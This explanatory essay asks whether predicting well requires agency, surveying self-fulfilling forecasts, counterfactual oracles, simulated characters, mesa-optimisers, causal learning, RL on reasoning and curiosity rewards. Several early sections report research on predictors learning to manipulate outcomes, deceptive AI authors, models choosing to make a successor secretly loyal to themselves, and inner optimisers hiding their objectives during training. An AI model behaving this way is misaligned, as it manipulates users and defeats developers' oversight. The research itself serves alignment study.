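In Abram Demski's 2019 story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", people argue over whether a machine that predicts whatever its users ask will learn to manipulate them. The story compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit by making their own bets come true. Whether a real predictor has a similar incentive depends on how its developers train and select it.

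Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, used a simple task to test whether a predictor would learn to steer events. A program repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so zero was the best forecast for both. But if the program forecast more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way, which reduces only the current error, did not learn to exploit this. The researchers then added an outer process that trained many copies and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Although the measure of error was unchanged, programs trained this way often learned to make the bad forecast, because it reduced their total error by the time of the next comparison.

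The same outer process led simulated news recommenders to change their users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving programs between separate copies of the environment, so that no program could benefit from its own influence. This worked in the simple task but not with the recommenders.

| Training or selection | Does it reward influence? |
|---|---|
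| Scoring forecasts against fixed past data | No, because the forecasts can't change the data |
| Retraining on whatever followed the last forecast | No, but the predictor may settle on a self-fulfilling forecast by accident |
| Keeping the versions whose published forecasts came true | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on the later accuracy of published forecasts | Yes, if the reward reflects the effects of publication |
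| Rewarding only answers that nobody reads | Not through the readers |

With retraining, the starting point can determine the result. In the bank example, if a program first announces 40%, runs will occur at 10% of banks, and the retrained program will announce 10%. If it first announces 60%, it will end up announcing 99%. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, an essay responding to Demski's story, describes a similar process in which users keep asking a machine the same question. Each answer takes the previous one into account until the answer stops changing, so the machine reaches a self-fulfilling forecast without searching for one.

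Bengio's consequence-invariant training relies on fixed past data, which removes the reward for influencing events but doesn't determine what the predictor will do after release. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that a model's own forecasts never affected its training data, so the data give it no reason either to account for this influence or to ignore it. A model might ignore it, or it might search for a forecast that will come true once people read it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such a search would favour worlds that are easy to predict, and they note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. This is a gap in the case for past data, but it shows only that training permits the search, not that training makes it likely.

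Connecting a predictor to a planner can create the problem too. *Predictors as Agents* describes a planner that uses a predictor's forecasts to choose actions, and those actions then affect what the predictor observes. If the predictor is rewarded for accuracy, it could steer the planner towards results that are predictable but worse by the planner's own standard. AIXI's separation of prediction from planning therefore requires a predictor with no incentive to influence what the planner does.

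### An oracle that earns its reward when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the incentive. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer automatically. At all other times people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing. Its reward is:

R = I × S(F, o)

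- I is 1 if the machine hides the answer, and 0 otherwise.
- F is the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, and o is the oracle's answer.
- S is a score that is highest, on average, when o is the expected value of F.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it. If banks suffer runs 10% of the time when there is no forecast, it will answer 10%. Announcing 99% would cause a run only if people read the forecast, and in that case the oracle can't earn a reward.

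Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The oracle was predicting profits in a world without its forecasts, so its error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones. This is a problem for an investor but useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

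The method has practical limits. A machine must be able to check the hidden answers, so an oracle can learn whether a treatment works only if someone tries the treatment while the oracle's answer stays hidden. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer. Hubinger and colleagues add that other AI systems might predict what the oracle would have said and act on it.

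Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the oracle is an agent that wants reward and would escape if it could. Their design removes its reason to manipulate people but does not turn it into a pure predictor.

Accuracy alone can't decide between 10% and 99%, but a public predictor doesn't have to choose. It could report both: "10% if you announce less than 50%, and 99% otherwise." The newspaper would then have to choose, and it could do so openly. Self-fulfilling forecasts show that careless training can make a predictor agentic, but not that prediction requires agency.

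### Predicting people who have goals

Knowing what a landlord and a tenant each want makes it much easier to predict the next line of their quarrel. In "Language Models as Agent Models" (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that language models infer the beliefs and aims of a text's likely author and use them to predict what comes next. In the essay "Simulators", published the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished the model from the characters it produces. A model can continue a speech by a general who wants war and then one by a pacifist, without having either aim itself.

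A bare language model only gives probabilities for the next word. A program produces a speech by picking one of the likely words, adding it to the text and running the model again. This turns a prediction of what a character would say into something the character says. If a scaffold also carries out the character's instructions, the whole system acts much as the character would, and it matters little to the people affected that the model was only predicting.

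Hubinger and colleagues proposed using models to predict what human researchers would write, for example about AI safety. Their main concern was that the model might predict an AI author instead. When GPT-3.5 wrote a short article about the future of AI, it credited an AI writer at the end. The likely author of a work can also depend on its date. A very strong chess game in 1990 was probably played by two very strong human players, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly played by a program.

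The better the work someone requests from a predictive model, the more likely it is that an AI would have written it. Suppose that one research paper in a thousand is by an AI, that half of the AI papers would solve a certain problem, and that only one human paper in a million would. If someone asks for a paper that solves the problem, the model should assign a 99.8% probability to an AI author. If the model also predicts that advanced AIs will deceive people, it may produce a deceptive paper. That paper could do harm even if the model is less capable than the AI it is imitating.

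Hubinger and colleagues' main remedy is to ask the model only for work that people could plausibly have done and that the model is able to produce. This has become harder since 2023 because AI systems now produce some of the best new mathematics, so excellent work is now evidence of an AI author.

### Whether goals in the text become the model's own

Several experiments have tested whether characters in the training text affect how a model behaves as an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between a safe action and a harmful one that would help an AI keep or gain power. In one question, the AI could make its successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI itself.

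A model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. When the researchers removed most text about AI, this fell to 31%. When they instead added documents about AIs that behave badly, making up about 1% of the text, it rose to 51%. Adding the same amount of text about AIs that behave well instead reduced it to 9%. The added documents described situations like those in the questions, so the researchers also used questions for which they had written no documents. On these questions, the documents about bad behaviour made no difference, while those about good behaviour reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6%.

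The effect of the good stories lasted when the researchers trained the models further as chat assistants. With a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, 9% of the choices made by the assistant trained on these stories were harmful, compared with 34% for the ordinary assistant. But the assistant trained on the bad stories also did better than the ordinary one, so a model doesn't simply adopt whatever goals appear most often in its training data.

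These results are good evidence that a model's expectations about AI characters influence the character it plays. They are weaker evidence about goals, because each test was a single choice between two written options, and the models could not carry out long tasks.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues added short comments to about 10% of the training documents, in which an assistant character judged the text by a written set of values. Models that read these comments throughout training made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than models that read them only near the end. The difference was about 4 percentage points for a smaller model and 19 for a larger one trained on more text. The benefit shrank when the later chat training did not match the character, which suggests that chat training had to connect the assistant with a character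 the model already knew. Tice and colleagues, however, found that adding their stories only at the end worked almost as well, so it is not yet clear how much timing matters.

Training on a narrow task can change the character too. *Social Priors* (2026) cites a finding that models trained further on insecure code behave badly in many other situations. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that traits spread to subjects outside the training data in a regular statistical pattern across several families of models. But *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) notes that describing the trait in prompts during training can make it appear less elsewhere. One plausible explanation is that the model learns to associate the behaviour with the prompt rather than with its usual character.

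Predicting people well probably requires some representation of their goals, but a system can represent a goal without pursuing it. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish honestly predicting an agent from being one. A detective can be 90% sure that a suspect will lie without lying herself. Developers introduce agency when they have a text predictor speak as a character and give that character ways to act. The character may then have tendencies that nobody chose.

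### Optimisers that training might produce

A predictor that never speaks as a character might still contain an inner optimiser with its own aim. In "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), Evan Hubinger and four colleagues considered whether training could produce a mesa-optimiser, a network that itself searches possible outputs for the one that best meets some internal objective. They thought this more likely when tasks are varied and the network is too small to store a separate rule for each, because a general search method takes up less room.

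A network's internal objective needs to agree with the training score only on the training examples. In the worst case, a network with a different objective that could detect it was in training would predict well to keep developers from changing that objective.

But many searches inside a predictor would be harmless. A network that predicts grandmasters' chess moves might search for moves that help White win, because grandmasters do. That search ends when the network outputs its probabilities, and the network need not have any goal about who wins the actual game. By contrast, a network with the goal of predicting accurately over the next ten years could advance that goal by making the world more predictable. Finding a search like the chess one in a network would be little evidence that the network has such a long-term goal.

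In a 2023 paper, Hubinger and his colleagues are fairly optimistic about predictors. They argue that prediction is a simple objective, so it should be easier to instil than most others, and that training on text is relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents. They wanted tools for inspecting networks to provide the remaining assurance. Their comparison with other kinds of training seems reasonable, but it doesn't show how likely a particular predictor is to be safe.

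Gwern argued that a predictor with limited time may have to choose its calculations based on their results. This kind of learned search comes closer to showing that prediction requires agency than self-fulfilling forecasts or predicted characters do, but it only requires the predictor to aim for a better answer to the current question.

### Hostile hypotheses in the universal prior

In 2016, Paul Christiano described how agents inside a pure predictor might manipulate its predictions. Solomonoff induction gives the most weight to short programs, and some of these simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings might evolve. These beings could work out that people elsewhere were using Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. If they controlled the output of the program simulating them, they could print correct data for years and then a false prediction when that served their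 purposes.

Such a program could outweigh the true explanation, which has to describe both the laws of physics and where in the universe to find the sensor that produces the data. Suppose the laws take 400 bits and the location takes 600. The beings could choose to imitate sensors that matter to someone's decisions, so their program might specify the same data in fewer bits. If it needed 900, it would have 2^100 times the weight of the true explanation, and the predictor would follow it almost completely.

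If the beings' program made a false prediction, it would lose its weight as soon as the real data contradicted it. If the prediction were self-fulfilling, the data might never contradict the program. Solomonoff's guarantee limits how often false predictions can occur, but not how much harm a single one can do.

There are good reasons to doubt this would happen in practice. Nobody knows whether the beings' program would be shorter, and they would have to work out a lot about a world they cannot observe. Simulating a universe until it produces a civilisation would also take an enormous amount of computation, so a predictor that favoured fast programs as well as short ones would give the beings' program much less weight. Neural networks do not run through all possible programs, and no real one could simulate such a universe in detail.

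A real predictor could make a related mistake without simulating anything, though. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model might infer that its training data came from a simulation run by a future AI, and then predict whatever that AI would make happen next. The model would only need to give this hypothesis enough weight, and people already take it seriously. In both cases, the predictor has no goal of its own but bases its predictions on a hypothesis about an agent that has one. Christiano's argument therefore shows how agency could enter even an ideal predictor, but not that predicting well requires having a goal.

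## How much can be learned without acting

A predictor that never acts can learn only from the data people give it. The acquisition claim is that a system can gain general ability only by pursuing goals. This would be at least partly true if some important knowledge came only from intervening in the world. Knowledge of causes is the obvious candidate, because two things can occur together every time without either causing the other.

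### Two explanations of the same data

Suppose a house has one lamp in the hall and another on the stairs. Each is on half the time, and they are always both on or both off. The stair lamp may have a sensor that responds to the hall lamp, or a hidden timer may control both. Someone who only watches will see the same thing either way, however long they watch. But the two explanations disagree about what would happen if a visitor turned on the hall lamp by hand. If X is the hall lamp, Y is the stair lamp and 1 means "on":

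P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1 if the hall lamp controls the stair lamp

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 if a timer controls both

As in the example of the prize and the frog, "do" marks a value that someone set from outside.

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that for any system of causes, another system produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. If the quantities in the first system are related, one can build the second by letting a single hidden cause set all of them, as the timer does. For almost every system, even someone who knew the result of every possible experiment could not answer some questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with treatment.

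In one example, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But 25% would survive if doctors gave the drug to everyone, and 40% if they gave it to nobody. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else, and doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant people have. A predictor trained on these doctors' records could forecast survival accurately under current practice, but relying on it to change that practice could cause many more deaths.

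The theorem is about what can be learned from observations alone. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it doesn't make causal inference impossible, because observations combined with assumptions can be enough. If we knew that nothing else controlled both lamps, and that the stair lamp couldn't control the hall lamp, their perfect agreement would show that the hall lamp was the cause. Much more general assumptions often let researchers recover parts of a causal structure, and Bengio's Scientist AI relies partly on a preference for short causal explanations. But such assumptions can be wrong, and more data of the same kind may never expose the mistake.

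### What an adaptable system has to know

A system may not need causal knowledge if its surroundings never change. For example, if a hall lamp and a stair lamp are always on at the same times, it can predict the stair lamp correctly by looking at the hall lamp. This stops working when a visitor switches only one of them. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system that copes with enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

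Their agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, which doesn't affect the facts it is about. The agent knows how its surroundings have changed but gets no further training. If it makes the best possible decision after every change in a very broad class, an observer can work out the causal structure behind its success from its decisions alone, except in rare cases where the numbers happen to cancel out. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered model has small errors, which grow roughly in proportion to how far the decisions fall short.

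In the lamp example, suppose an agent can take a sure payment of 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 if the stair lamp is on. It knows that with probability q someone has turned on the hall lamp, and that otherwise someone has turned off the stair lamp. If the hall lamp controls the stair lamp, the bet is worth q, so a good agent takes it when q is above 0.4. If a timer controls both lamps, the bet is worth half of q, so a good agent takes it only when q is above 0.8. By varying q and seeing when the agent switches to the bet, an observer can find out which explanation the agent's decisions fit.

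Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor can't make random decisions there to see what happens. To judge the patients' risks well, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases, what side effects it has, and which symptoms each disease causes.

Richens and Everitt's theorem is good evidence that general ability requires causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that a system must act to get it. The theorem covers systems that only classify or predict, so it would apply to an oracle that answered questions about changed circumstances. The later world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that act over many steps. Richens and Everitt also point out that a system can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. Together with Bareinboim and colleagues' result,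 this means an adaptable system needs either correct assumptions or data from experiments, though it need not run the experiments itself.

### Learning from other people's experiments

Someone who reads about a clinical trial can learn from the experiment without giving anyone the drug. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, make this point about language models, whose training text includes scientific papers and descriptions of how programmers found faults. If a diary records that a visitor turned on the hall lamp on ten evenings and the stair lamp came on every time, a predictor can learn from the diary alone that there is strong evidence against the timer explanation, which gives this result a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

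The record must include how people chose their actions. If the visitor turned on the hall lamp only on evenings when she knew the timer was about to start, the diary would be misleading, like the records of the expert who knew which box held the prize.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system could also learn how to experiment from records alone. They generated causal structures that each linked five variables, A to E, in a different way. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then took the action that made a chosen variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a neural network only to imitate recordings of this expert. The recordings covered 1,277 structures, and D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly.

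The researchers then let the network act in new cases where the best way to raise E was through D. It ran the experiments, discovered the link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in any one case, it learned to test only the relevant ones, including in combinations it had never seen.

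The network's performance depended heavily on the variety of the recordings. With 428 causal structures instead of 1,277, it handled the new link less well, and with 195 it did poorly. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers replaced the experiments with passive observation in both training and testing. So the network had learned from recordings how to investigate a new system, but it still had to experiment on that system to do well.

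Researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a word game. One of three features (colour, shape or texture) earned a reward, and the model could change an object's feature to test whether it was the one. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the features ever earned the reward. Chinchilla could then handle games in which the third feature did, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. In some cases it did much worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer. The ability is fragile, but Chinchilla acquired it solely by learning to predict text.

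These results count against the idea that a system must practise experimenting to learn how to do it. They are weaker evidence about science, where there are far more possible causes and investigators don't start with a list of them. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems with some active training to learn more robust strategies.

A predictor can learn without acting if someone else runs the experiment, though it has to wait for the result. In the house with two lamps, it could suggest that a person turn on the hall lamp by hand, predict the result under each explanation, and update its probabilities when the person reports what happened. When there are many possible experiments, something also has to choose among them, and curiosity may be useful for that.

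### What reinforcement learning adds to prediction

Acting might also build skill. A medical student can read everything about stitching a wound and still do it badly the first time. Developers give language models a kind of practice through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

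Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how models did on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. They counted how many problems a model solved in one attempt and how many it solved at least once in up to 1,024 attempts. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems it had not trained on.

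| Steps of reinforcement learning | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate for single attempts but slightly reduced the range of problems the model could solve at all. To see how both can happen, suppose a model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts. With 256 attempts at each problem, it has a 92% chance of solving that problem at least once. If training raises its success rate to 50% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, its average single-attempt success rate rises from 1% to 25%, but it can now solve only one of the two problems, even with 256 attempts at each.

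On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Some correct answers could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, the original model had produced at least one valid solution. Results in programming were similar, and guessing is unlikely to explain them because a solution has to pass a series of tests. In one group of programming problems, though, the trained model solved one that the original never solved.

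Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training did not give the models new ways of reasoning. By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, solved a wider range of problems than the original. In this comparison, passive learning extended a model's abilities more than practice did. But DeepSeek-R1 had gone through reinforcement learning, so the model imitating it was again learning from records of another model's practice.

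Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the benefits of reinforcement learning without further training. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's most likely solutions even more likely, a sampling method could do the same. Their method raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. There are too many possible answers to calculate this exactly, so the program writes a draft, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point, and tends to keep the versions to which the model assigns a higher probability, without checking whether they are correct.

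With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 74.8% of a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 49.6% under ordinary sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On programming problems it scored 57.3%, slightly above the trained model's 53.7%. The method generates almost nine times as much text per answer, so training is still useful when there are many questions to answer. Karan and Du's largest advantage over reinforcement learning, nearly 60 percentage points in programming, is weaker evidence for the method because training had made that comparison model worse than the original.

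The two studies are good evidence that these models already had much of the skill that reinforcement learning seemed to teach. But they covered fairly small models and problems that take a single written answer. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result, and suggested that models might learn something new from longer interaction with an environment. They also note that programs such as AlphaGo Zero found new strategies without starting from human examples, so reinforcement learning can create new abilities in some settings. Language allows far more possible answers than Go does, and a model that strays far from what it learned by prediction mostly writes nonsense.

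### The dispute in 2026

Researchers were still divided in 2026. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies existing behaviour. It also reports that reinforcement learning works less well on Llama models than on Qwen models, which fits the view that its effect depends heavily on what a model has already learned. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that recent models without the final stages of training could solve difficult tasks with no examples to follow, although few of their attempts succeeded.

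*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the loss of range. It proves that once a model's strategies have become specialised, any training step that raises its average success rate on a single attempt must lower its success rate on at least one problem. Because the proof treats training as a change in how often the model uses strategies it already has, it can explain why a model might lose solutions but can't show that training never produces a new strategy.

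The loss may also be partly avoidable. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the problems that models lose the ability to solve are mostly ones they originally solved only rarely. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and training gives it eight attempts, it will almost certainly fail all eight, leaving no success to reinforce. In the study, holding the model close to its original behaviour on such problems preserved more of these rare solutions.

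By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training that follows a curriculum can take a model beyond its original abilities. This is plausible because practice on easier problems could make a model succeed often enough on harder ones to learn from them.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution, so whether a model already has an ability depends on how many attempts it gets. As with the 100-step project, a slightly higher success rate at each step can let a model often finish long proofs that it almost never finished before. The model can then prove things that were out of its reach in practice, even though no single step is new.

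AI systems have since proved theorems that were not in any training data, such as the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, so a system can go well beyond the results it was trained on. These proofs don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because measuring that would require giving the original model the same tools and number of attempts. I would be surprised if practice contributed nothing, given how much small improvements in reliability matter for long proofs.

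### Who has to act

A system can do mathematics without intervening in the outside world, because the axioms determine what follows from them. It has to try out arguments and check them, but it can do this with no aim beyond solving the current problem.

If nobody has ever taken a drug, and existing knowledge of biochemistry isn't enough to predict its effects, it has to be tested on cells, animals or people. A technician could do this at a predictor's suggestion, or a laboratory robot could run a fixed procedure. The system that learns from the result doesn't have to run the test or want the drug to work. The claim that acquiring knowledge requires goal pursuit is therefore too strong if it means that the learner itself must pursue goals. It is much more plausible as a claim about where knowledge comes from, since a predictor that learned from human records would get much of its knowledge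 of causes from people who had acted for their own reasons.

Having a person approve each experiment adds little delay when the experiment takes a month and approval takes an hour. In software, however, a program could run thousands of tests while a person was still reading about the first, so developers have a strong practical reason to let a system run its own experiments there, even if it could in principle learn the same things from experiments run by others.

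## Whether open-ended learning needs curiosity

A system that runs its own experiments still needs questions to investigate. People who think general intelligence needs curiosity argue that much of human knowledge came from problems that people set themselves. In the 1670s, for example, Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a cloth merchant in Delft, looked at lake water through lenses he had made himself and found it full of tiny living things. Nobody could have asked him to study microbes, because nobody knew they existed. On this view, a system that waits for tasks would learn only what those tasks led it to learn.

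The example is good evidence that nobody can list every worthwhile question in advance. But people also discover a lot while working on problems that others set. The British government offered a prize for a way to find longitude at sea, which led John Harrison to spend decades building clocks that kept time on ships. A popular chat assistant receives more questions in a day than any scientist asks in a lifetime, so it is unlikely to run out of tasks. The more serious worry is that nearly all those tasks concern things people already wonder about.

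### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict what a system produces. The observer sees the system's products one after another, such as a series of inventions or proofs. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

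- novelty: for any fixed t, later products keep getting harder to predict, so for every T there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T);
- learnability: seeing more of the series makes any given later product easier to predict, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t′ is later than t.

A series of coin tosses fails the learnability condition because seeing a thousand tosses doesn't help predict the next one. The history of mathematics seems to meet both conditions. A mathematician in 1800 could have guessed the theorems of 1810 better than those of 1950, but would have found the theorems of 1950 less surprising after reading each further decade of mathematics.

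The result depends on the observer. The same theorems would be unlearnable for a young child and not new to a being that already knew them all. Hughes and colleagues reply that the definition becomes objective once someone has chosen the observer, but leave open whether all reasonable observers would agree. They also point out that novelty and learnability don't guarantee coverage. A program could invent ever stranger chess problems without learning any chemistry, so an open-ended system need not be general.

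This definition doesn't mention goals or curiosity, so a process could be open-ended without any tendency to seek out new things. But it allows a system to be its own observer. A system that chose projects because they were new to it and it could learn from them would be curious in roughly the ordinary sense.

### Three ways to reward curiosity

Researchers have tried to build such systems by giving them an intrinsic reward, which the system computes from its own learning or surprise. The simplest version rewards an agent for being surprised. Deepak Pathak and colleagues used it in "Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" (2017), where the reward at each step is:

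r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂ − φ‖²

- φ (phi) is a list of numbers that describes what the agent sees next.
- φ̂ is the agent's forecast of that list.
- ‖φ̂ − φ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two.
- η (eta) is a constant that sets the size of the reward.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an agent should instead get its reward for becoming better at predicting. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed this idea for robots in the 2000s under the name of learning progress:

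LP = e(t − τ) − e(t)

Here e(t) is the agent's average recent error at some activity, and e(t − τ) is its average error a little earlier. In one of their experiments, a robot dog on a play mat at first tried to bite and hit things more or less at random. It later came to bite the toy it could bite and hit the one it could hit, although nobody had rewarded it for this.

A third kind of reward measures how much the agent finds out about which description of the world is true. Laurent Orseau and colleagues call agents that maximise it knowledge-seeking agents. *AIXIjs* (2017) defines the information gain from an observation as the fall in the entropy, or uncertainty, of the agent's beliefs:

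IG = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after), where H = −Σ w × log₂ w

Each w is the weight the agent gives to one hypothesis. Suppose, as in the AIXI example, that only two hypotheses remain, with weights 2/3 and 1/3. The uncertainty is then 2/3 × 0.585 + 1/3 × 1.585, or 0.918 bits. Action A gives a reward of 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, so taking it once removes all of this uncertainty and is worth 0.918 bits. Action B gives a reward of 0.7 under both, so it removes no uncertainty and is worth nothing.

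Suppose the agent can also watch someone toss a fair coin. The table shows the average reward for each activity, with squared error as the measure of surprise.

| Activity | Prediction error | Learning progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking A for the first time | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.918 bits |
| Taking A again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taking B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watching the coin | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

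An agent that seeks prediction error will watch the coin forever, because each toss is as surprising as the last. It will even choose the coin over action A, which would teach it something, because the coin is slightly more surprising. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because such an agent could spend all its time watching static on a screen. An agent that seeks learning progress gets no reward from the coin because its prediction error never falls, and one that seeks information gain gets none because neither heads nor tails favours either hypothesis.

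Noise can also distract knowledge-seeking agents if their designers define knowledge badly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares an information-seeking agent with an entropy-seeking one, which values observations for being hard to predict. In the example above, the entropy-seeking agent would value the coin at 1 bit and action A at only 0.918 bits, so it would prefer the coin's noise.

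*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both agents eventually act optimally in any deterministic computable environment. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict what would follow from actions it doesn't take. An agent like AIXI, which explores only when that serves some other reward, may never learn this much.

These better rewards are harder to use, though. Nobody can calculate information gain over all computable hypotheses, so engineers approximate it with a single learned model of the environment. Learning progress is easier to measure, but a lucky run of guesses can look like progress. A reward for progress also gives an agent no reason to persist when its error will stay flat for months before it falls, as often happens with a hard proof.

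### Curious agents in video games

Pathak and colleagues reduced the noise problem by changing what the agent predicted. They trained a network to identify which action had led from one view to the next, and used the features it relied on as φ. Leaves blowing in the wind would then matter little, because they don't help identify the agent's action. With no reward from the game, their agent learned to complete about 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros*.

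Yuri Burda and colleagues tested the method much more widely in "Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" (2018). They trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. Agents that used the learned features still outscored a random player in about 75% of the Atari games, and agents that used random features did so in about 70%.

Burda and colleagues noted that this result partly reflects how people design games. A player who dies usually goes back to the start, which is already familiar, so a curious agent learns to stay alive. Designers also tend to put new scenery behind each obstacle. When two curious agents played *Pong* against each other, they kept the ball in play for longer and longer instead of trying to win, until the rallies broke the emulator. Here curiosity rewarded something different from the game's own goal, because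 a long rally earns no points.

The same study also tested the noisy TV by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Pathak's features couldn't filter out this noise because the agent's own action caused it. The television greatly slowed learning, although some agents still found their way through the maze after much longer training.

Later in 2018, Burda and three colleagues introduced random network distillation. The agent tries to predict the output of a second network, whose internal numbers are random and never change. It receives its prediction error as a bonus, which is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks for familiar ones. The agent doesn't have to forecast random events. With this bonus added to the game's own reward, agents averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with about 4,750 for an average human player.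 Earlier agents had often scored nothing, because the game gives no points until the player completes a long series of correct moves.

In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It trained a family of policies with different amounts of curiosity and learned which to use. Approaches other than curiosity have also succeeded. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. Go-Explore scored 25% more than a human expert on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

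The Atari results are good evidence that some pressure towards new situations helps when rewards are rare. They are weaker evidence about open-ended learning, because each game has a limited number of things to find and an agent can eventually run out of new ones.

### Open-ended processes without a curious learner

Natural selection has produced new kinds of organisms for billions of years, and biologists can learn to understand them, so it seems open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition. It doesn't select for novelty itself. Organisms with useful variations leave more descendants, and each new species changes the environment of its neighbours, creating new problems for them. A flower with a deeper tube, for example, favours insects with longer tongues. So open-endedness doesn't strictly require curiosity, although natural selection has been extremely slow, and it has produced curious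 animals that learn far faster than species evolve.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried to capture some of this open-endedness in "Abandoning Objectives" (2011). They evolved networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze with many dead ends. The usual method keeps the robots that finish closest to the exit, which favours a robot stuck behind a wall next to the exit over one that has started on the long way round. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and keeps robots with a high score for:

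novelty(x) = the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours

Here x is the place where a robot finishes, and its neighbours are the places where other robots have finished. On the harder maze, novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while selecting robots for closeness to the exit succeeded in 3. None of these robots was curious. Each followed a fixed rule for turning sensor readings into movements, and only the process that selected the robots favoured new behaviour.

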